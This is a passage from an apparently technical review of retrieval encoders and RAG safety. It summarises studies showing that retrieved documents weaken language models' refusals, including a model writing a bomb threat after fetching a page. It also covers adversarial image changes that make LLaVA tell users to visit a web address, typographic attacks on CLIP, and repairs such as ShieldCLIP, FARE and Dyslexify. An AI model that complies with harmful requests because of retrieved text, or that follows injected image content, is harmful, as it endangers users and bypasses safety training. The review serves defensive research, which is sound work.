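where p⁺ is the probability of passage d among the right passages for query q, and p⁻ is its probability among the wrong ones. Suppose fluent prose is twice as common among the right passages, whatever the subject. Fluency then adds log 2, or about 0.69, to a passage's score. If language models write more fluently than most people, their passages get the same bonus.

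Two experiments support this account. In the first, the team trained retrievers with wrong passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so the right and wrong passages had all been marked as relevant to something. The average score was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under the standard method, but the retrievers also became less accurate. In the second, the team computed the average direction from human-written to machine-written embeddings and subtracted it from every passage's vector. On five of the datasets, this reduced the preference to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the retriever.

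An earlier explanation was that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a language model can easily predict. Xion and Nejdl tested this by attaching a word-predicting layer to each retriever and checking whether the more predictable version of a passage also scored higher. It did about half the time, as it would by chance, and 46.1% of the time for the MS MARCO version of Contriever on SciFact. The test may not measure predictability well, because the added layer came from BERT and the retriever's weights no longer matched BERT's.

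Huang and colleagues still treat perplexity as one of several stylistic features that relevant and machine-written passages share. But its correlation with retrieval scores was between −0.021 and −0.033 across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, so it accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in those scores.

The preference for machine-written text also affects how to interpret AdvBench-IR, whose harmful passages were machine-written and competed with human-written Wikipedia text. LLM2Vec ranked a harmful passage first for 99% of the malicious queries, and the preference could have raised that figure. LLM2Vec ranked the right harmful passage first for 61.35% of the queries. The preference is less likely to have raised this figure, because the main competitors were other machine-written passages.

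### Queries that reveal who is asking

A retriever can also fetch different documents for different people, because the wording of a query often reveals something about who wrote it. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested five encoders, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba, and BM25, a keyword-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query.

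Their political test used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, about the same article and the same aspect of it. For the top k results, usually ten, the lean of a query is

lean(q) = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

All six retrievers returned more right-leaning results for the right-leaning query than for its partner. The average gap was 0.023 to 0.045 for the encoders and 0.043 for BM25. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean of ten results by 0.2, so a gap of 0.023 amounts to one such replacement in about nine searches, and a gap of 0.045 to one in four or five. A slant this small would barely change a chatbot's answers if they followed the documents about as closely as in Kim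 and colleagues' experiments.

BM25, the keyword baseline, has no embeddings and no training that could have given it a political slant, yet it showed about as large a gap as the most slanted encoder. Much of the effect may therefore come from askers and journalists on the same political side using the same words. On real questions from two Reddit forums, BM25 showed no gap across all its results, many of which were off topic, but its gap among relevant articles alone was among the largest.

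Tang and colleagues argue that the encoders respond to more than vocabulary. They scored how strongly each query's words lean left or right, adjusted for that statistically, and still found gaps of 0.018 to 0.031 for the encoders in the paired test. But after the same adjustment, BM25 had a gap of 0.038, the largest of all. BM25 responds only to words, so the adjustment must have missed much of the vocabulary's effect.

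The paired queries also differ in content. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about lifting people out of poverty and the right-leaning one is about lost jobs. A retriever that returns different articles for these queries may just be returning what is relevant to each. Tang and colleagues don't regard all tailoring as harmful, but they worry that results that confirm what someone already believes could deepen polarization.

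Their health test is a clearer case, because the person wants the same answer however they phrase the question. The test used 4,999 patients' questions from an online medical service, rewritten by software to add features of African American Language, a group of dialects with their own grammar and pronunciation. Each retriever had to find the original doctor's reply among 112,165. The score for a query is 1 divided by the rank of that reply. All six retrievers did worse on the rewritten questions. The average loss was 0.023 to 0.051 for the encoders and 0.024 for BM25. A loss of 0.05 is equivalent to the reply dropping from first place to second in one search out of ten.

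Some of the rewritten questions are awkward in ways that no dialect explains, so part of this loss may reflect a general sensitivity to unusual wording. The researchers also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had linked to African American Language with 659 in mainstream English. The gaps for the encoders were mostly larger, from 0.034 to 0.091. But these questions came from different patients with different complaints, and words such as "periods" and "baby" helped distinguish the two groups. Translating the dialect questions into mainstream English before the search didn't close the gap, which suggests that the questions' topics account for some of it.

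## What retrieved text does to a safety-trained language model

A RAG system may give a harmful answer because the retriever supplied a harmful page, or because the language model became more likely to answer once it had any pages in its input. A better encoder would do little about the second cause. Researchers can separate the two by changing the documents while keeping the question and the language model the same. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 do this in different ways.

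### Harmless paragraphs from Wikipedia

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* compares eleven language models with and without retrieval on 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, the researchers retrieved the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia and told the model to answer only from them. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then labelled the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. For example, the share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The retriever used the keyword formula BM25 rather than an encoder.

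The researchers examined three possible factors: how safe the documents are, how safe the model is without them, and how well the model uses them. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
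| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a perfect document filter would achieve. Since only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, the overall rate for Llama 3 8B is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

If the filter replaced every harmful set with a harmless one, the rate would fall to about 7.9%, undoing only about a seventh of the rise from 0.3%. The share is about the same for GPT-4o and close to half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rise was much smaller. These estimates may overstate the filter's effect, because the questions that retrieved harmful documents were mostly about malware, and the models might have answered them more often anyway.

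The researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents and found two patterns. In some answers, the model put information from the documents to harmful use. For instance, given a document about police tracking cars by GPS, one model advised the user on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

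Telling the model to answer from a set of documents weakens the comparison, because the instruction itself may encourage it to answer, regardless of what the documents contain. The 16 categories of harm also include tailored financial advice, so not every unsafe answer was dangerous.

Models that were safer without documents also tended to be safer with them (the rank correlation is 0.83), but their rates of unsafe answers without documents were poor predictors of their rates with documents. Llama 2 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents. With harmless documents, the rate rose to 7.8% for Llama 2 7B and 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who tests models only without documents could easily miss that difference.

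The third factor partly explains Gemma 7B's low rate of unsafe answers, because the model often failed to find information in the documents it was given. On ordinary questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the questions. The other ten models were each right at least 63% of the time.

### Agents that search for themselves

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that could choose whether to search. It compared these agents with the same models without retrieval, and with "uncensored" versions of the open models, altered to remove the internal feature that triggers refusals. The table shows how often each system refused harmful tasks from SafeArena, a test for web agents.

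| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | Not available |

Scores for harmfulness and bias also got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval. In their main tests, the refusal rates support this only for the questions about bias. On the two sets of harmful requests, every Wikipedia and web agent refused at least as often as the uncensored version of its model.

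The bias results are also hard to interpret. The researchers shortened one set of questions to forms such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An agent that looks up and reports the employment figures can score worse than a model that declines to answer, even if it hasn't stereotyped anyone.

Further experiments varied the retrieval, using Llama 3.2 3B. A single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety, and up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents each, reduced safety only slightly more. Better search queries raised the share of needed documents that appeared in the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7% without making the agent less safe, and its safety improved a little on several measures.

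Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safety. But they measured retrieval accuracy on factual claims, so it's unclear how much the documents for the harmful requests improved. They also didn't test the agent with irrelevant documents, or with the search instructions but no documents. The instructions could therefore account for part of the effect, as the researchers suggest.

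One of their extra tests did use embeddings. With ColBERTv2 as the retriever, Llama 3.2 3B refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 65% for the Wikipedia agent in the table. It also refused less often than the uncensored model, which refused 54% of the tasks in this test. On the other set of harmful requests, the figures were 68% and 78%. This result supports the researchers' conclusion better than the main tests do, but the agent ran on different software from the Wikipedia agent, so the retriever may not be the reason for its low refusal rate. Refusal rates also fell in larger models, though by less. Gemma 3 27B refused 91% of the tasks without retrieval and 70% with it.

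### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested irrelevant pages as well. They took 320 harmful requests and paired them with 1,405 real web pages, so no retriever had to choose anything. A language model had rated each page for its relevance to the request and for its stance, from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. The prompt told the model under test to fetch the page and carry out the request based on its content. GPT-4o then scored the response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages for eight open models:

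| Page | Harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off topic | 1.72 |
| Relevant, opposes the request | 2.25 |
| Relevant, neutral | 2.71 |
| Relevant, enables the request | 2.91 |
| All relevant pages | 2.66 |

An off-topic page did no harm on average, so fetching a page and having more text to process can't explain the rise. A page that opposed the request still raised the score by 0.45. In one case, Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after fetching a page on how to respond to bomb threats.

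A page's stance mattered at least as much as its relevance, which Nawal and colleagues emphasise. Enabling pages raised the score by 1.11, and opposing pages raised it by only about 40% as much. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because pages with different stances may also differ in length or authority. The way the pages reached the model mattered too. When the researchers pasted the same pages into the prompt instead of having the model fetch them, the average score was 2.47, so much of the rise remained without any tool.

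### Whose knowledge ends up in the answer

Nawal and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B to find out whether the harmful content came from the page or the model. They gave each model 100 requests with opposing pages and found 26 and 28 cases, respectively, in which the page had made the answer more harmful. In these cases, the models' answers had average harmfulness scores of 4.15 and 4.29, while the pages averaged 2.35 and 1.93 when scored as if they were answers. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers didn't appear on the page.

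The word counts are weak evidence, because a model that paraphrased the page would also produce new word sequences. A better test checked what each model already knew by giving it a version of each request that got around its refusal, with no page in the prompt. With opposing pages, answers were more harmful on requests the model had been able to answer in this test. The 14B model averaged 4.15 on those requests and 2.25 on the others, and the 7B model averaged 3.73 and 2.40.

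The researchers also measured the probability that a response would begin with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry". They tried each opposing page as it was, and again after replacing the words that named the harmful subject:

| Page | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Same page, subject words replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

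Replacing the words restored most of the lost refusals, although the page still argued against the act. This suggests that a page's discussion of the subject reduces refusals, even when the page contains nothing harmful to copy. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers describe the 50 requests per model in this test as cases where the page had increased harm, but they had counted only 26 and 28 such cases. Choosing cases this way would also exaggerate the drop.

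The finding that the harm comes from the model and not the page is fairly well supported for two models and for pages that oppose the request. This experiment didn't test pages that enable the request, which might well supply harmful content of their own.

The effect of opposing pages also varied widely between models. Among the open models, scores rose by an average of 0.70 points for the four Qwen models and 0.20 for the other four. Scores also rose for six closed models, by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by as much as 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The closed-model figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, on which opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six models by at least 1.75 points. The open-model averages include such requests.

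### Documents with and without the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench to separate the effect of unsafe information from the effect of a change in context. They tested models with no articles, with the article that held the harmful answer, with related articles that lacked it, and with random articles on safe subjects such as gardening. Three safety classifiers judged each answer, which counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it.

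All five models were least safe with the article that contained the answer and safest with the random articles. With related articles, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B were about as safe as with no articles, or safer. Phi-4 14B was slightly less safe, and only Qwen 2.5 7B became clearly less safe. In one case, its response said that the articles didn't contain the information about a chemical weapon, then gave advice from the model's own knowledge.

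This seems to contradict Nawal and colleagues, but the two studies agree on the three models they both tested. Opposing pages raised the harm score of Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.93 and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.17, though the smaller rise could be chance. They did not raise the score of Gemma 3 12B. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of models, since half of the open models Nawal and colleagues tested were Qwen models.

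The type of question may matter as well. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only requests for information, not requests to write harmful content. A related article gives a model little help with a request for information if it doesn't contain the answer, but a model can write a speech denying climate change from any article on the subject. The other studies include requests like that, which might explain why Llama 3 8B did so much worse with harmless paragraphs than Llama 3.1 8B did with related articles.

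The good results with random articles may overstate how safe the models are. The prompts told the models to use only the articles provided, and many of the refusals just said that the articles lacked the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count these separately from safety refusals. A model that declines because it can't find bomb-making instructions in the articles may still pass them on when it finds them.

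### Judges that disagree

Language models or classifiers do the scoring in all four studies, and they don't always agree about what is harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with those two were 0.47 and 0.48.

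The disagreement between the classifiers depends largely on the subject. ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of the answers about fraud, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0%, about twice as many as Llama Guard. None of the four ShieldGemma policies the researchers applied is specifically about fraud.

All three judges broadly agreed on the pattern across the four conditions, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than the absolute rates. A 9.2% rate from one study is not comparable to a rate from another study that used a different judge.

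### What a safer encoder could change

Models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B comply more readily with harmful requests when they use retrieval than when they don't, even if the encoder retrieves only harmless documents. The fault lies in how the models respond to these documents and isn't inherited from the encoder, which retrieved the right ones for the question. A safer encoder therefore can't fully fix the problem.

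In principle, an encoder could do more by withholding every relevant page when the request is harmful. The results with off-topic pages suggest that this would return refusals to roughly their normal level. But the encoder would also withhold pages that warn against the act or offer help.

Harmful documents still make unsafe answers more likely. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers four times as often when at least one document was harmful as when all were harmless. When BehnamGhader and colleagues gave the same model mostly harmful passages, a classifier flagged 67% of its answers. In RAG-Safety-Bench, models like Llama 3.1 8B were about as safe with related articles as with none, so keeping out the one article that contains the answer would prevent most of the drop in safety.

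Biased or false documents can also do harm when the request is harmless and the model has nothing to refuse. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the bias of the answers rose in step with the bias of the documents. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a similar problem with facts in much newer models. When search results contained a wrong answer, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted it between 49% and 59% of the time. Even when they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer 33% to 40% of the time. Each model answered only 90 questions, so the small differences between models mean little.

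### Newer models

There is much less evidence about refusals in current models. Every model in the four main studies dates from 2025 or earlier, and most are small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

The closest evidence for a 2026 model concerns tools in general. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested multimodal language models on harmful requests with and without tools. Tools increased every model's rate of failing to refuse on all three collections of requests, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, at 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them.

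Retrieved text may have little to do with that rise. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) points to another part of an agent's input, the descriptions of its tools. If those descriptions weaken refusals, an agent could become less safe before it retrieves any text.

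## Repairs made in the encoder

When a fault does come from the encoder, a developer can change its output vectors, retrain its weights or switch off parts of its internal computation. Existing systems can use the repaired encoder without being retrained only if its vectors for ordinary inputs stay close to the old ones. Most repairs therefore have to change some vectors a lot and leave the rest almost unchanged.

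### Removing a direction from the vectors

The oldest of these repairs subtracts an unwanted direction from every vector. Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues applied it to CLIP's text embeddings in 2023, in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. They embedded prompts that name an attribute, such as being male or female, and used the results to find the directions that encode it. With a single direction v of length 1, the repair replaces each embedding x with

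x − (x · v) v

This takes almost no computing power, and nobody has to retrain the encoder. The main objection is older than the method. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg raised it in 2019 against similar repairs to word embeddings, in *Lipstick on a Pig*. An invented example shows the problem. The first number stands for gender, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (−1, 0), and the second for everything else about the word:

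| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Nanny | (−0.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| Captain | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| Mechanic | (0.5, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |

After the repair, every job is equally similar to "he" and "she", so an association test such as WEAT finds no bias. But "nurse" is still close to "nanny" and far from "captain", and the second number in each word's vector still shows which gender the word was associated with. Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern in real embeddings that other researchers had debiased. Words originally associated with the same gender still clustered together, and a classifier could recover the original association.

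A good WEAT score is weak evidence after a repair that removes what WEAT measures. LEACE avoids this particular failure by making the groups' averages equal, but non-linear networks can still recover the attribute.

### Redirecting unsafe content

Another approach is to retrain CLIP so that an unsafe text or image gets roughly the same vector as a safe one. Poppi and colleagues built ShieldCLIP (September 2026) on their group's Safe-CLIP (2024). Both rely on synthetic training data, because collecting real unsafe images on a large scale is neither ethical nor practical. A language model rewrites an ordinary photograph's caption to include a harmful concept, and an image generator creates an image from the new caption.

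Safe-CLIP treated everything produced in this way as unsafe. But a caption about fraud can produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room can produce a disturbing picture of surgery. Training that moves the office picture away from its original vector damages the encoder's representation of offices for no benefit.

ShieldCLIP labels the new caption and the new image separately. Its dataset has 195,000 sets of four items: a real photograph, its real caption, the rewritten caption and the generated image. Automatic classifiers did the labelling. When people checked 1,000 of the generated pairs, they agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels. The labels produce four cases:

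| New caption | New image | Share of the data | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Moves both towards the real caption and photograph, and keeps them close to each other |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Moves only the caption |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Moves only the image |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both at their original CLIP vectors |

For an unsafe caption t̄ whose real counterpart is t, the term that moves the caption is

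loss = −cos( T(t̄), T₀(t) )

where T is the text encoder in training and T₀ is the original, frozen one. Training lowers the loss by giving the unsafe caption the vector that CLIP used to give the real one. Similar terms hold real photographs, real captions and safe generated items in place.

When Poppi and colleagues used only loss terms that pull vectors towards fixed targets, unsafe text never retrieved a harmful image, but every unsafe image retrieved a harmful caption. Their full method adds contrastive terms to prevent this.

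The table gives the percentage of harmful results in several tests. In the retrieval tests, each query was unsafe, the collection contained both safe and unsafe items, and only the top result counted.

| Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, new synthetic data | 95.2% | 62.9% | 3.5% |
| Text to image, Safe-CLIP's data | 90.9% | 51.4% | 14.4% |
| Image to text, new synthetic data | 95.4% | 71.2% | 20.8% |
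| Image to text, Safe-CLIP's data | 90.5% | 57.7% | 22.6% |
| Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38.1% | 21.8% | 3.5% |
| LLaVA's descriptions of sexual images | 58.6% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| LLaVA's descriptions of other disturbing images | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

An unsafe image still retrieved a harmful caption about a fifth of the time on the two synthetic sets. On three collections of real unsafe images, the rate was at most 0.4% in either direction. Those tests were probably easier, since the original CLIP also gave fewer harmful results on them (41% to 66%).

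The image generator's results seem reliable. The prompts in the table are real ones from the web. The classifiers that judged the pictures had also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, which could have inflated its results, but a separate classifier found a similar drop, from 24.8% to 1.8%. When 20 people compared ShieldCLIP with three other repairs for safety, it received 88% to 90% of their preferences, with ties split equally.

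Both the new data and the separate labels seem to have helped. With Safe-CLIP's method and the new data, 8.1% of Stable Diffusion's pictures were still harmful. With ShieldCLIP's method, the rate was 7.4% on the old data and 3.5% on the new. It was between 0% and 1.3% for prompts from four other collections, including some written to get around safety measures. However, these prompts weren't written to get around ShieldCLIP itself, and an attacker who could test prompts on it might do better.

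The results with LLaVA are harder to interpret. With the original encoder, LLaVA described one photograph as a sink filled with red liquid that appeared to be blood, and suggested that someone was injured. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink full of water and a black spoon floating on top. The second description counts as safe, but it is wrong about the liquid, the most important thing in the picture. A fall in "harmful" descriptions therefore partly measures how often LLaVA describes something that isn't there. The language model has no access to the pixels, so it can't detect the mistake. An accurate description or an open refusal would be more useful to a blind user or a moderator checking for violence.

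The repair also worsens performance on some ordinary inputs. CLIP's accuracy on Food-101, a test of recognising dishes in photographs, fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. Changes on five other classification tests ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.3. Stable Diffusion's pictures became somewhat less realistic. Their FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs, rose from 14.7 to 17.8.

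Some of the remaining harmful retrieval results from how the training loss was weighted. When Poppi and colleagues gave more weight to the loss terms that move unsafe items, the rate of harmful image-to-text retrieval on the new data fell from 20.8% to 8.2%. However, FID, where lower is better, rose to 19.6, and the generated images matched their prompts less well. By design, the repair also leaves CLIP's social bias largely in place.

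### Resisting invisible changes to an image

An attacker can also move an image's vector without adding anything a person would notice. A digital photograph stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. Changing every value by at most 4 is hard to see, but a carefully chosen change of that size can make a multimodal model produce whatever text the attacker wants. In an example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA correctly described an ordinary photograph of a street, but responded to an altered copy by telling the user to visit a web address.

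Their repair, FARE, trains a new image encoder φ to give altered images the vector that the original encoder φ₀ gave the unaltered one. For an image x, the loss is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with |z − x| ≤ ε

where the condition applies to every colour value and ε sets the largest allowed change. Each round of training has two parts. A search of ten steps looks for the alteration that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from its target, and training then adjusts the weights to bring the vector back. This needs no labels or captions. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, at about 0.2% of the computing cost of training CLIP.

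Using the original vector as the target keeps the new encoder compatible with systems that already use CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the vector for an image moves only a little, its cosine similarity to any text t changes only a little:

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ₀(x)‖)

If the longer of the two vectors has length 10 and the distance between them is 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. That is a loose guarantee for CLIP, where the similarities for "clock" and "taxi" can differ by only 0.02. Guaranteeing that such a close decision stays the same would require a distance below 0.05. The bound shows why the approach makes sense, but tests are needed to measure how well it works.

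Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA 1.5 without changing anything else. The scores below are averages over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages aren't plain percentages.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Changes of up to 2 | Changes of up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained on changes of up to 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
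| FARE, trained on changes of up to 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Nothing else in LLaVA changed, so the improvement must come from the new encoder. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model inherits a property of its encoder. OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model, showed the same pattern. Its score under the stronger attack rose from 0.4 to 14.3, while its score on unaltered images fell from 53.0 to 47.5.

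Even with the more resistant encoder, the stronger attack still lowers LLaVA's score by about 60%. The encoder also lowers scores on unaltered images. The largest proportional loss was on questions about text in the picture, where the score fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6. Reading depends on fine detail, and an encoder that is less sensitive to tiny changes may also lose some of that detail.

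The training target also matters. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to keep choosing the correct ImageNet label for altered images. With the same allowed change of 4, it left LLaVA scoring only 55.2 on unaltered images and 24.0 under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons. First, TeCoA trains only on the ImageNet labels, so it can distort the vectors for other subjects. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on a vector's length, but LLaVA uses the length too.

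### Finding the parts of CLIP that read

A sticky note changes the pixels substantially, so researchers have looked for a repair aimed specifically at misleading words. In CLIP's image encoder, the attention heads in every layer pass information between the vectors for image patches and the summary vector for the whole image.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested when information about a written word reaches the summary vector. After each layer, they trained one linear classifier to identify the object in the picture and another to identify the word added to it. The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer, while the word classifier did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%. The information about the word seemed to come from the attention heads rather than the other parts of each layer.

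To find the heads responsible, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head:

score = attention from the summary vector to patches with text / attention from the summary vector to all patches

They added up this fraction over the photographs and ranked the heads by the total. Starting from the top, they switched off one head at a time by setting its contribution to the summary vector to zero. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. They ended up switching off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of the 576 in the largest.

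A further experiment supports the claim that these heads cause the errors. Within a head, the summary vector can attend to itself instead of the picture. Misleading words affected the classification less as Hufe and colleagues raised the share of attention the vector gave itself, and more as they lowered it.

Depending on the encoder, switching off the heads raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading words. Accuracy on three ordinary tests never fell by more than 1.8 points. The repair also worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading text had cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the repair raised it to 81.4%.

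The repair makes the encoders worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested them on picking the word shown in a picture from a short list. The smallest encoder's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest's from 74.8% to 54.5%. The repair can't distinguish a misleading sticker from the label on a medicine bottle, and the researchers recommend it only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

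In one of their comparisons, a much simpler defence gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five encoders, for example 80.0% against 75.3% for the middle one. A text detector found the words in each picture, and a program blurred them before the picture reached CLIP. The test may favour blurring, since the words were in standard computer fonts and probably easy to detect. Blurring also has to run on every picture, while switching off heads adds no work once the search is done.

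### Two newer ways to find the heads

A head can direct a lot of attention to a word without passing on anything specific to it. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the attention score with one that also considers what the head transmits. They choose a random direction u in the head's output. Let A_j be the attention the head gives to patch j, V_j the amount of u in what that patch would contribute, and F the sum of A_j × V_j over all patches. The effect of directing slightly more attention to patch j is

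effect = A_j (V_j − F)

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a word, but every patch contributes the same amount, V = 1. Then F is 1 and the effect is zero, despite the high attention score. If instead only the word's patches contribute, F is 0.9 and their combined effect is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. The method averages the positive effects over many random directions, compares patches with text to patches without it, and selects heads that score well above the average for their layer. The method used 1,280 unlabelled images and took less than a minute for each encoder.

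In November, the team published another method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They train a small network to split each head's output into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and collect the images that activate each feature most. The images for a Siamese cat feature will resemble one another, while those for a writing feature may include a book cover, a watermarked beach and a street sign, which have little in common except text. The method measures this resemblance with CLIP's own embeddings and switches off the heads whose features have the least similar images.

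This score doesn't require adding text to the images or knowing where text appears in them. But it can fail if the same few words appear throughout the collection. CLIP then places pictures with the same word close together, and a feature for writing starts to look like a feature for an object. With only five different words, the correlation between the smallest encoder's scores and the measured effects of switching off its heads fell from 0.61 to 0.17.

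The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP encoders. For the last column, an image-editing model added misleading words to photographs in forms such as neon signs and billboards.

| Repair | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Photographs with added signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| November method | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
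| November method with a trigger | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

Dyslexify does a little better in its own paper's tests, averaging 68.5% on RTA-100. The November method isn't more accurate than the July one on these tests, although it achieved the largest single gain of any method here, 46.9 points for one encoder on a small set of photographs with sticky notes.

Its more useful addition may be the trigger. With it, the version in the last row switches off a head only when the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output for pictures without text. This cut the average loss on ordinary photographs from 1.0 point to 0.2, and the largest encoder's loss from 3.3 points to 0.4. But the trigger responds to any text that activates the heads strongly, including text the user wants the system to read. The November paper doesn't measure how much reading ability the encoders lose.

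Its control experiment is more thorough than those of the earlier papers. For each encoder, the team switched off 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set and drawn from the same late layers. On the photographs with added signs, the average effect of the random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the encoder. Switching off the selected heads gave gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set for every encoder, though by only 0.2 points for the largest. This is good evidence that particular heads matter in CLIP, although the method doesn't always find a set much better than the best random one.

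These heads seem to respond to how writing looks rather than whether it makes sense. When the researchers replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the heads ranked in a similar order on the type of score the July method uses (rank correlation 0.98 for the smallest encoder and 0.79 for a larger one). Switching off such heads is therefore unlikely to remove false labels while leaving true ones.

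### Small gains in multimodal models

Dyslexify changes only what the attention heads add to CLIP's summary vector. LLaVA and similar systems use the vectors for image patches, which can still carry the misleading word to the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the repair's usefulness in these systems.

The two newer methods deal with this by setting a selected head's output to zero for every patch. They also search for heads in each multimodal model's own encoder, so the heads don't have to match those found in CLIP. Even so, the July method gained less than two points.

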